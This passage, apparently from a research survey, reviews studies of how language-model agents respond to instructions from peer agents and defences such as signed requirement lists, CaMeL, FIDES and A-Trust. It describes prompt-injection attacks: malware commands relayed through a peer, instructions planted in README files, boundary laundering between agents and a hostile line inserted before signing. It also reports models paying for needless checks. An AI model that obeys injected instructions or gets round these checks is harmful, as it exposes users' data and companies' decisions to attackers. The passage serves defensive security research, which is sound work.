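A follow-up test with three models gives another reason to doubt that peers get special treatment. The researchers replaced the terminal with a tool that only checked whether another machine was reachable. The direct and document routes still worked, because the models passed the tool the malicious command along with the machine's address. The peer route failed on all three models because the second agent kept only the address, so adding an agent blocked the attack. When the researchers instead used a file-search program that can also run commands, the peer route worked on all three models again.

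A company that gave one of the models in the experiment a terminal and let other agents send it commands would have been taking a serious risk, whether the model complied out of trust or obedience. But the cause affects the remedy, because teaching models to be wary of AI senders would do little good if they obey anyone who fills the caller's role.

### Changing only the label on a source

A cleaner test of trust keeps the content the same and changes its stated source. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave models earlier answers to a question and attributed them to human experts, to friends or to other language models. The models moved further towards answers attributed to experts than towards those attributed to other models, even when the expert answers were wrong. This is the opposite of what the popular claim predicts. However, "expert" implies being competent as well as being human, so the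 result doesn't show that models prefer people in general.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) cites a study in which language models and people, both acting as judges, trusted a text more when it was labeled as human-written than when it was labeled as AI-written. Rating a text is very different from running a command, but a strong general preference for AI sources should have shown up in this test.

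Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared a model's trust in a peer with its trust in itself. They had three copies of the same model debate, with each reading the others' answers before answering again. They tested three open models with 8 to 10 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards.

Suppose a copy has answered X and a peer has answered Y. The researchers measured how far the copy leaned towards the peer's answer as

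$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each answer. They then swapped the two texts, so that the peer's argument appeared under the label for the copy's own earlier opinion, and the other way round. Not a word of either argument changed. The new labels moved $m$ towards whichever text the model now had as its own, by 0.75 to 1.30 depending on the model. That multiplies the odds of choosing that answer by between 2.1 and 3.7. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt, with the label unchanged, shifted $m$ by about 0.03 at most.

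These models therefore gave a peer's argument less weight than their own. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they give a peer's word special authority, but it doesn't show whether they would give a human's argument more or less weight than a peer's.

Batra and colleagues also varied the peer's description. Changing its track record on similar questions from poor to strong moved $m$ by 0.56, 0.88 and 1.91 in the three models. Changing its status from an ordinary member of the public to a tenured professor moved $m$ by only 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79. All three models gave a professor with a poor record less weight than a peer with no description. Relying more on track record than on status looks fairly sensible, but the record is only text in a prompt, so an attacker who can write a peer's description can give it an excellent record.

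Peers can have a lot of influence without any special trust. After twelve rounds of debate, the three copies were nearly always right together or wrong together. Batra and colleagues turned this into a number of independent voters,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the copies' correctness. If their mistakes are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0 and the group counts as three voters. If they always succeed or fail together, $\rho$ is 1 and it counts as one. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, the debating groups counted as between 1.02 and 1.07 voters. Copies that reconsidered the same questions alone counted as between 1.70 and 2.10. If three of the company's agents discuss a supplier's claim and all accept it, their agreement may be worth little more than one agent's opinion.

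### Where a message appears

Models also treat the same text differently depending on where it appears, even when no other agent is involved. For *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 30 long tasks in which agents worked through code, email, calendars, web pages and other material. They planted identical malicious instructions in different places and counted only the cases where the agent had read the instructions.

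In software projects, an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed planted instructions 2.6 times as often when they were in a README or TODO file as when they were in a code or data file. One attack, which involved SQL injection, worked 79% of the time from the README, 59% from the TODO file, 28% from a data file and 11% from a code file. The agent may have followed instructions in README and TODO files more often because these files normally tell people how to use a project and what to do next. An instruction to delete files failed wherever it was placed.

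GPT-4o was most easily misled by web pages, reviews and local files, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro was more easily misled by documents on a shared drive and calendar entries. A ranking of sources based on one model may therefore not hold for another.

A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean a model distrusted the message. In the tasks that used office tools, GPT-5.4 explicitly refused or flagged only about a third of the instructions that failed. It ignored the rest and continued its task. GPT-4o ignored 81% and refused fewer than 1%.

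Guo and colleagues also trained a separate model to write attacks and choose where to put them. They trained it only against GPT-4o, then tested it on GPT-5.4 in 30 new cases. It succeeded in a third of them, while three standard attack texts failed every time, even in the same positions. Newer models have therefore become much better at resisting familiar wording of the kind Lupinacci and colleagues used. Repeating their six prompts on a current model might well produce almost no successes, but that would be little evidence that the model could resist an attacker who adapts.

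### Does a tool result carry more authority?

Developers often give a model another agent's answer as a tool result, because calling an agent works much like calling any other tool. If models give tool results extra weight, they might trust a false claim more just because it arrived as a tool result.

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The model had to give the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain if it had no good basis for an answer. Bronder planted a wrong code in the conversation and varied how it got there.

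| How the wrong code arrived | How often the model gave it |
|---|---|
| First study: in the model's own earlier statement | 0 of 22 |
| First study: in a tool result | 14 of 24 |
| First study: in a tool result marked as unchecked | 15 of 24 |
| Repeat four days later: in the model's own earlier statement | 0 of 24 |
| Repeat four days later: in a tool result | 7 of 24 |
| Third study: in a tool result announced in advance | 57 of 60 |
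| Third study: in plain text announced in advance | 60 of 60 |

The third study casts doubt on the explanation, suggested by the first two, that tool results have special authority. The user told the model to inspect two records, one in a tool result and one in plain text, and the wrong code appeared in one or the other. The model accepted the code almost every time from either place, so plain text was enough once the user had said it was relevant.

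Bronder points out that this doesn't prove the two formats equal, because both scores were too close to the maximum to show a small difference. The task was also very simple. Successes fell from 14 to 7 within four days, with the same model name and the same design, which is a reason not to read too much into one run of a small test.

Still, the third study suggests that whether a prompt marks content as relevant may be a better question than which format models trust. A prompt instructing the buyer agent to "use the mail agent's summary" also marks that summary as relevant. A false claim in the summary may then succeed for the same reason the announced plain text did.

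The wrapper that marked a record as unchecked didn't reduce the number of wrong answers, but it made the model abstain more often, including when the record was right. In Hu's experiments, marking a claim as unverified made most models far more cautious. The two tests were too different to explain why their results differ, but developers shouldn't rely on such a label until they have tested it on their own system.

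Claude Opus 5 wasn't generally gullible. In a separate run, Bronder gave it a tool for checking the assignment against a reliable source and invited it to do so. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave the wrong code, although 96 of them contained one.

### Turning trust up and down

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer the most direct evidence that trust between agents causes harm, because the researchers set the amount of trust themselves. They ran 1,488 conversations between an agent that held sensitive information and another that needed some of it. In one example, a project manager's agent needs a team's total payroll for a budget, and the other agent should give the total without revealing each person's name and salary.

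The researchers set trust to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and recorded how often the first agent disclosed more than the task required. These are the averages over 19 scenarios when the agents ran on a software kit called AgentScope:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

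The rise is large in every model, but part of it comes from the experiment's design. The trust setting also controlled how strictly the agent had to limit its disclosures and how much detail it should add, and an agent with looser limits and orders to add detail will naturally disclose more. The experiment therefore shows what happens when developers tell an agent to be open with a peer, not how much a model trusts peers without such instructions. It also has no comparison with a human who asks for the same information.

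The software kit also made a considerable difference. At the lowest trust setting, DeepSeek's model disclosed too much in 12% of conversations on AgentScope, 26% on LangGraph and 38% on AutoGen. Xu and colleagues used the same prompts and settings with each kit, so a company could change how much its agents reveal just by moving them to another kit.

Xu and colleagues also report that higher trust helped agents complete more tasks, and they describe a trade-off between usefulness and safety. However, the success rates they give for Llama-3-8B are identical to its rates of excessive disclosure. Those figures don't establish a trade-off, though one is plausible.

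When models have good information about a partner, they can err mostly by being too cautious. Chu and Huang gave seven models 324 scenarios with imperfect partners. Each scenario had three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, check a partner's work or pay for a backup. The rules included how partners performed and the cost of each action and error, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly.

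GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%, and they often paid for checks they didn't need. In 32 scenarios where an early check cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. In one case, six of the seven models spent 0.30 on a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Some models also skipped checks that were worth their cost.

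A model that trusted its partners blindly would not behave this way. But the scenarios make the judgment easier than it would be in practice, because a real mail agent doesn't come with an accurate statement of how often it passes on a lie. The result suggests that careless reliance on peers isn't a fixed trait of language models, and it probably depends a great deal on whether the prompt draws attention to reliability.

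### What developers tell their models

The companies that build models also set rules for how those models should treat other agents. These rules depend mostly on the sender's role, and very little on whether the sender is a person or a machine.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company's Claude models should behave. It calls the parties whose instructions Claude should act on "principals". A principal can be a human or another AI agent, depending on its role in the conversation. Claude should treat instructions from an agent that isn't a principal as information. If an agent passes on an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that somebody approved, rather than as an approval.

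The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, similarly gave no authority to quoted text, attached files or tool outputs by default. The model was to treat any instructions in them only as information, unless a developer or user told it to follow those instructions.

The second agent in the malware experiment had standing instructions that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so the calling agent was legitimately in charge. Under either company's rules, a model would normally do what that agent asked, just as it would for a human in the same position. But neither company asks a model to do whatever its principal wants, so it should still have refused to install malware. The model misjudged the request, and a different attitude to AI senders wouldn't necessarily have prevented that.

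The mail agent's job is to report what arrives in the inbox, so the buyer agent's model should treat "send the draft before Thursday" as information about what a supplier wants. But the model can infer this only from the prompt. If the developer inserts the summary where an employee's request would normally go, the model has good reason to treat it as an instruction. The rules are also only goals for training. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh its label, so a model may sometimes treat even a correctly labelled summary as an order.

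### The version of the claim that survives

The claim that language models trust other agents more than they trust people is not well supported. The experiment behind it changed the wording and the agent's job as well as the sender, and dangerous commands sent through a peer agent succeeded only slightly more often than those sent directly. The studies that directly compared human and AI labels found that models favored the human label, although they tested opinions and ratings rather than dangerous commands.

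The evidence much better supports the narrower claim that models tend to do what the party in charge of them asks, and to accept claims that their prompt presents as relevant, often without checking where the request or claim came from. Developers regularly put other agents in charge of models or present the agents' claims as relevant, so models tend to trust them. Models would probably trust a person in the same position just as much, though the experiments so far don't prove that.

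A fairly small experiment could test this question on current models. It would give a model the same requests, labelled as coming from "an employee" in half the runs and from "another agent" in the other half. Within each half, the model's instructions would sometimes put the sender in charge and sometimes describe the sender as a source of information. If changing the sender's role made a large difference and changing the label made little, the wording of developers' prompts would matter more than any attitude that models have towards each other. Some of the requests should be harmless, because otherwise a model that refused everything from agents would get a perfect safety score even though it would be useless in a pipeline.

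## What protects an agent when a verified peer sends harmful instructions?

Suppose the reviewer agent passes every check in the handshake, and nobody has tampered with its code. While reviewing the draft contract, it opens a reference document from the supplier that contains a hidden instruction to recommend a much larger advance payment. It sends that recommendation to the buyer agent over the authenticated connection. A reviewer agent that had misread a clause might send the same message, and the buyer agent's code couldn't distinguish the two cases.

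### A signed list of what the user asked for

One defence is to write down the user's requirements at the start, protect that list as it passes between agents, and compare the final decision with it. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a system with four agents. An orchestrator reads the user's request, two workers propose settings, and a merger combines their proposals into a decision. The 48 main tasks were invented business requests about IT access, payments and new suppliers. Each had three settings to choose, two mandatory requirements, some preferences and some distracting text. An agent that forgot the key requirement and followed the preferences would break that requirement.

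The orchestrator's model writes each requirement as an exact quote from the request, together with a rule that code can evaluate. For example, an employee might write, "If the contract runs for more than 24 months, the advance payment must not exceed 10%." The rule would be

$$\text{months} > 24 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{advance} \le 10.$$

Ordinary code drops any item whose quote isn't in the request, then signs the list with a key that is never exposed to any model. Code on the receiving side verifies the signature before any worker starts. After the merger decides, code checks the decision against every rule. If a rule fails, the merger gets one chance to correct the decision, and if it fails again, the system does not act.

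The researchers compared this with an ordinary structured list that nobody checks, and with a checked list that has no signature. They tried each under five conditions, which they call threats, although one has no attacker and another is an honest summary. The table gives the share of tasks in which the small model Qwen3-8B carried out a decision that broke a requirement:

| Condition | Unchecked list | Checked, unsigned | Checked and signed |
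|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| An honest intermediary shortens the list | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| An attacker changes a requirement in transit | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% |
| A worker reads a false "revised requirement" | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| The merger reads that the requirement is only advisory | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Over the three attacks, unsafe decisions fell from 69.4% with the unchecked list to 9.0% with the signed one. But the signature helped only when someone changed the list in transit. Against the other two attacks, the unsigned list did equally well because the improvement came from checking the decision in code. Qwen3-8B also broke requirements in more than half the tasks without an attack, so much of the benefit came from catching the model's own mistakes.

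Most of the safety came from refusing to act. Without an attack, the system with the signed list got 43.8% of tasks right, the same as with the unchecked list, and refused 39.6%. When an attacker changed the list, it refused 97.9% of tasks and completed none. Refusing is much better than paying the wrong amount, but it could still satisfy an attacker who only wants to stop the work.

Checking decisions with code worked better than asking another model to check them. During the attacks on the worker and the merger, 61 first decisions broke a requirement. The code flagged 78.7% of them, and a model with the same information flagged 59.0%. The model also raised far more false alarms.

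Two somewhat larger models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, gained less. Without an attack, their rates of unsafe decisions rose from 2.8% and 8.3% of tasks with the unchecked list to 11.1% and 16.7% with the signed one, because the code sometimes enforced a rule that the orchestrator had copied incorrectly. Signing still stopped every change made in transit. With the unchecked list, those changes led to unsafe decisions in 83.3% and 100% of tasks. For a model that rarely forgets requirements, the main reason to sign the list is therefore to protect it from tampering.

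### One hostile line before the signature

Chen and colleagues then attacked the request itself by adding one line to the text that the orchestrator reads before it writes the list. The line withdrew or reworded the key requirement, or instructed the orchestrator to leave it out.

| Model | Unsafe with signed list, no attack | Unsafe after one hostile line | Unsafe after the line, with the proposed repair | Benign requests the repair refused |
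|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0% | 22.2% |

The quote check didn't help because the hostile line was in the text the orchestrator received, so a quote from it was genuine. In all 76 unsafe decisions under this attack, the list was already wrong when the code signed it, so the signature protected the attacker's version instead of the user's.

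Chen and colleagues therefore place the trust boundary at extraction, the step in which a model turns the request into a list. A control test supports this placement, because Qwen3-8B's system made no unsafe decisions under any of the five conditions when it was given a list built from the correct requirements. Code can protect the list after extraction, but it has no independent record of what the user meant.

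The proposed repair is a set of checks between extraction and signing. The most useful check finds sentences in the user's text that contain words such as "must" and blocks signing unless a valid item on the list covers each one. It caught all 76 cases.

The refusals in the last column overstate how much useful work was lost to the repair. Of the 22 harmless requests that it refused for Qwen3-8B, only 4 would have succeeded, while 7 would have ended in an unsafe decision and 11 would have failed or stopped. Correct completions fell from 43.8% to 35.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 63.9% to 61.1% for gpt-oss-20b, and stayed at 77.8% for gemma-4-12b.

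The perfect score against the attack is also a best case, as the researchers acknowledge, because they took some of the words that the checks look for from the templates they used for the attacks. An attacker could get the orchestrator to quote the employee's sentence about 10% exactly but write 50 in the rule, and the rule would pass the checks. The researchers also recommend showing the list to the user before anything irreversible happens, but they didn't test this. For a contract, that seems the better protection, because an employee can read a handful of rules in less than a minute. They tested no flagship models, so the rates for stronger models could be quite different.

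### Keeping instructions apart from data

The signed list constrains the decision but not what the models read beforehand. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan.

One defense uses two models. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program with all the steps. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails, documents and other untrusted text when the program needs something from them. Its answers go into variables that the planning model never sees. An injection that reaches the quarantined model can therefore only change the value of a variable (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

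If the employee asks the buyer agent to get the law firm's comments and save them, the program has steps for sending the draft, receiving the comments and saving them. A hidden instruction in the comments to email the supplier has no effect, because the program has no step for doing that.

A wrong value can still do harm, for example if the program takes an address from an email and sends the draft there. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and code checks the tags before each tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) works through an example in which a recipient's address from an untrusted email stays marked as untrusted. A company could then forbid sending confidential files to such addresses.

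CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the protection can fail when several protected agents work together. They built an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all with CaMeL and GPT-5.2. The user asked the agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

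The database agent and the orchestrator handled the text correctly as data. The orchestrator's program then put the instruction "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" before the summary and passed both to the notification agent. That agent treats whatever its caller sends as its user's request, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added an email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is open to it if even one tool returns untrusted data.

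Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One contains the instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The other contains named values, which only the receiving agent's program and its quarantined model can use. The interpreter that runs the programs refuses any call in which the instruction depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested this by dividing an existing benchmark's tools among several agents and running 949 attacks for each model and setting:

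| Model | Attacks that worked without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The average depends mostly on two older models, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any help. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and attackers who adapt have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition. The drop from 0.2% to zero is small on this benchmark, but every attack in that 0.2% used boundary laundering, which an attacker who knew about the weakness would use.

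These defenses make agents finish fewer tasks. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data, so it couldn't add a step when a result required one. Sometimes an agent returned data for a slightly different date range, and the agent that called it continued without detecting the error.

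Multi-CaMeL also covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one caller and all agents run under the same interpreter. The buyer agent and the reviewer agent don't fit this design because they belong to different companies. The buyer's company can keep the reviewer agent's comments out of its own planning model, but it can't verify that the law firm does the same with the documents the firm reads. The interpreter also inherits a flaw from CaMeL that can leave a value marked as trusted even though untrusted data affected it indirectly.

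### Labels on everything an agent reads

FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), applies a similar idea to an agent that plans as it goes. According to *SPA* (2026), FIDES keeps two labels on the planning model's context, one for confidentiality and one for trustworthiness. The context takes on the labels of everything the model reads, and code checks them before each tool call.

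A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. After the model has read items $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the context may go only to people on every list:

$$\text{readers}(\text{context}) = \text{readers}(x_1) \cap \text{readers}(x_2) \cap \cdots$$

Suppose the company and the law firm may read the draft, and the company and the supplier may read the supplier's email. Once the buyer agent's model has read both, its context can be shared only with the company, the one reader allowed to see both. This prevents the agent from leaking the draft to the supplier, but also from sending it to the law firm. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that a context can quickly become too restricted in this way. FIDES reduces the problem by hiding untrusted items in variables, as CaMeL does, so that the email's labels don't spread to the context. Someone also has to label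 the company's data beforehand.

Newer tests show how much the choice of rules matters. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) implemented FIDES's rules in its own enforcement system and compared them with rules about where each argument of a tool call came from. Attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time under FIDES's rules and 0.9% under the argument rules, compared with 14.1% under the benchmark's built-in defence alone. But agents completed only 33.2% of harmless tasks under FIDES's rules, compared with 62.5% under the argument rules. A company should therefore prefer FIDES's rules only if the 0.3-point reduction in successful attacks matters more to it than the lost tasks.

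Labels are also easy to lose between agents. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that FIDES missed 25 of 30 cases in which information moved between sessions or agents, and raised an alarm in 94 of 140 cases where nothing had moved. The paper presents a competing tool that did far better, so the test cases may favor that tool. However, the misses fit what Peters-Gill and colleagues found at the boundaries between agents.

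A handshake can make labels more precise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an authenticated source could justify a less restrictive label. For example, the buyer agent's code could mark the comments as coming from the law firm instead of an unknown party. It should still treat the comments as data, because they may contain the supplier's hidden line.

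### Scoring messages for trustworthiness

A different approach is to judge each message before another agent reads it. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores messages on six qualities: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, lack of bias, clarity and language quality. Its method, A-Trust, measures a model's attention (the weights that determine how much each token affects the processing of another) instead of asking the model for its opinion.

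The model they used, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers. For head $h$ in layer $l$, let $\alpha_i$ be the weight that the last token gives to token $i$ of a message with $n$ tokens. The head's score is the geometric mean

$$a_{l,h} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

Averaging over layers leaves 32 numbers per message. The researchers built a dataset of more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message failed on exactly one of the six qualities. They then trained six simple classifiers to recognize the failures from the 32 numbers.

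In groups of agents under four kinds of attack, A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages, and it wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack. A prompt asking a model to rate the messages caught 50% to 68%. In a timing test, A-Trust took 0.41 seconds per message and the prompt took 11.7 seconds.

Filtering messages lowered the success rate of agent-in-the-middle attacks on physics questions from 94.6% to 23.5% when every agent was connected to every other. The system also keeps a record for each agent and removes any agent that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. This rule caught every malicious agent, removed no honest ones, and lowered the success rate of the same attack to 1.4%.

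That threshold would miss a patient attacker. If an agent sends one message per query, it can send 16 bad messages out of 20 and stay in the group. An agent that behaves well for a month and then sends a single false approval would stay far below the limit, so the filter would have to catch that one message. He and colleagues discuss attackers who know about the system but didn't test it against any.

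The factual score is the weakest of the six. At the chosen threshold, it caught 91% of false messages but also flagged 33% of messages that had no factual error, so the researchers sent uncertain cases to another model with access to Google Search. A search can check a claim about physics, but not whether the purchasing team agreed to send the supplier a draft. The supplier's email was false but otherwise relevant, clear, consistent and well written. A-Trust seems poorly suited to catching that kind of lie, though it may be useful against crude sabotage.

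### Passing on news of a compromise

In Khan and Syed's Agent-ZTA scheme, an alarm about one agent can reduce the permissions of others both up and down its chain. If the reviewer agent reads a hostile document, an alarm affects the agents working for it and the buyer agent's work on this contract, but not the buyer agent's other contracts.

The affected branch of work then goes into one of three modes: normal, restricted or "jail". In jail mode, an agent might still read approved diagnostic files but not write, publish or delegate anything. The mode is one of two further limits on the agent's original grant, $D_i$:

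$$E_i(t) = D_i \cap C(t) \cap K_i(t).$$

Here $C(t)$ is what the branch's mode allows, and $K_i(t)$ is what the policy allows given the latest reports about the agent and the agents that delegated to it. Reports count only for the actions they affect. In one of Khan and Syed's examples, doubt about the first agent in a chain stops the last agent from changing a file but not from reading it. If a required report is missing or too old, code outside the models denies the action.

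Withdrawing an agent's permissions is quicker than waiting for its certificate to expire and less drastic than revoking the certificate. If the alarm turns out to be false, a company can restore the permissions without issuing new credentials.

The scheme is still only a design, and it relies on some other system to raise the alarm. It therefore can't respond to an injection that no monitor notices, and it can't recall a contract that has already been sent. False alarms are also a risk, because anyone who can trigger them can stop the company's work. For the scheme to work between companies, the law firm would have to report its own security problems to a client's system promptly and honestly, which it may not want to do.

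Full revocation also takes time to reach everyone. Budzyn and colleagues propose a shared ledger that records withdrawn identities, but they note that a revoked agent could still open a new connection in the short period before the ledger's participants agree on the change.

### Proving that a task fits a policy

Budzyn and colleagues also propose a way to check a delegated task without reading it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that hidden data meets a condition without revealing the data. For a public policy $x$ and a secret task $w$, the proof shows that the sender knows some $w$ for which

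$$\text{Policy}(x, w) = 1.$$

The task's issuer would first put a commitment to the policy in the agent's signed credential. The commitment is a short value that fixes the policy so it can't be changed later. When the agent delegates the task, it attaches a proof that the content fits the policy. The receiving agent's code compares the proof with the credential and rejects the task if they don't match. This could help if the buyer agent had to send work through an outside broker, because the broker could verify that the package contained only permitted types of document without seeing the contract.

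Zero-knowledge proofs are an established technology, and checking a compact one takes milliseconds. Budzyn and colleagues only propose using them for agents' tasks, in a study they call primarily theoretical, and report no working system or measurements. Producing a proof takes much more computation than checking it, and each agent in a chain would add another proof to the message unless someone finds a practical way to combine them. Many compact proofs also depend on elliptic-curve mathematics that a large quantum computer could break, although versions based on hash functions avoid this.

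The larger problem is writing the policy, which has to be expressed as arithmetic conditions. "Only these three files" translates easily, but "advice in the company's interest" doesn't, and the researchers leave a tool that reliably translates ordinary instructions to future work. A malicious or mistaken task that satisfies the conditions still gets a valid proof. The buyer agent would benefit little anyway, because the law firm has to read the draft to review it.

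### The contract, with the defences in place

Suppose an employee asks the buyer agent to get the law firm's comments on the draft and prepare a new version. Two attacks are under way. The supplier's email falsely claims that purchasing has agreed to share the draft, and the supplier's reference document contains the hidden line about the advance payment. The company has already moved the mail agent to its own runtime, since otherwise that agent could change the checks.

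After the handshake, the buyer agent needs permission to send the draft. A broad permission to "share contracts with partners" would cover the supplier too, so the company issues one for this task only. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, tested permissions of this kind for agents that make payments. Each one contains a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action:

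$$H = \text{SHA256}(\text{task} \,\|\, \text{agent} \,\|\, \text{merchant} \,\|\, \text{action}).$$

It also contains a random number that the checking service accepts only once. In simulations, the service stopped every attempt to reuse a permission or redirect it to another merchant, and took about 3.8 ms per check at 10,000 payments a second. A checker that looked only at the signature and expiry date stopped none, but this was inevitable because it lacked the two checks needed to catch these attacks. The service's speed is the more useful result. For the draft, the law firm takes the merchant's place, and the permission covers one transfer of one file.

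| Defence, in order | What it catches | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake with the law firm | An impostor, or someone changing the draft on the way | The genuine reviewer agent, after it has read the hidden line |
| Permission for this task only | The supplier's attempt to get the draft, and any reuse of the permission | Harmful advice from the law firm, or a new permission that a deceived employee grants |
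| Mail summary and legal comments treated as data | Instructions in either that would add a step to the plan | False facts and bad clauses |
| Check of the new draft against the employee's rules | A 30% advance payment on a three-year contract | Harm that no rule covers, or a rule that the model copied wrongly |
| Revocation after an alarm | Further work by the compromised agent on this contract | Anything that happened before the alarm, or that nobody noticed |

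The company has to set the permission before the buyer agent reads any messages, or the supplier's false claim could influence who receives the draft. The employee's rules must also come only from the employee's request. If the developer puts the mail agent's summary next to that request, one line in the summary can remove the 10% limit before the code signs the rules, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

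A company that can't do everything should probably start with the narrow permission and the check before action. Together they stop both attacks in this example, and they need only ordinary code and a few rules from the employee. They will also sometimes delay legitimate work. If purchasing later agrees to share the draft, someone has to issue a new permission, and the company should confirm the agreement with purchasing directly instead of relying on the email.

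The supplier could also use the hidden line for something subtler than the advance payment, such as telling the reviewer agent to recommend shortening the warranty from two years to one. That advice would come from the right law firm, add no step to the plan and break none of the employee's rules, so a person who knows the contract would have to notice it before anyone signs.
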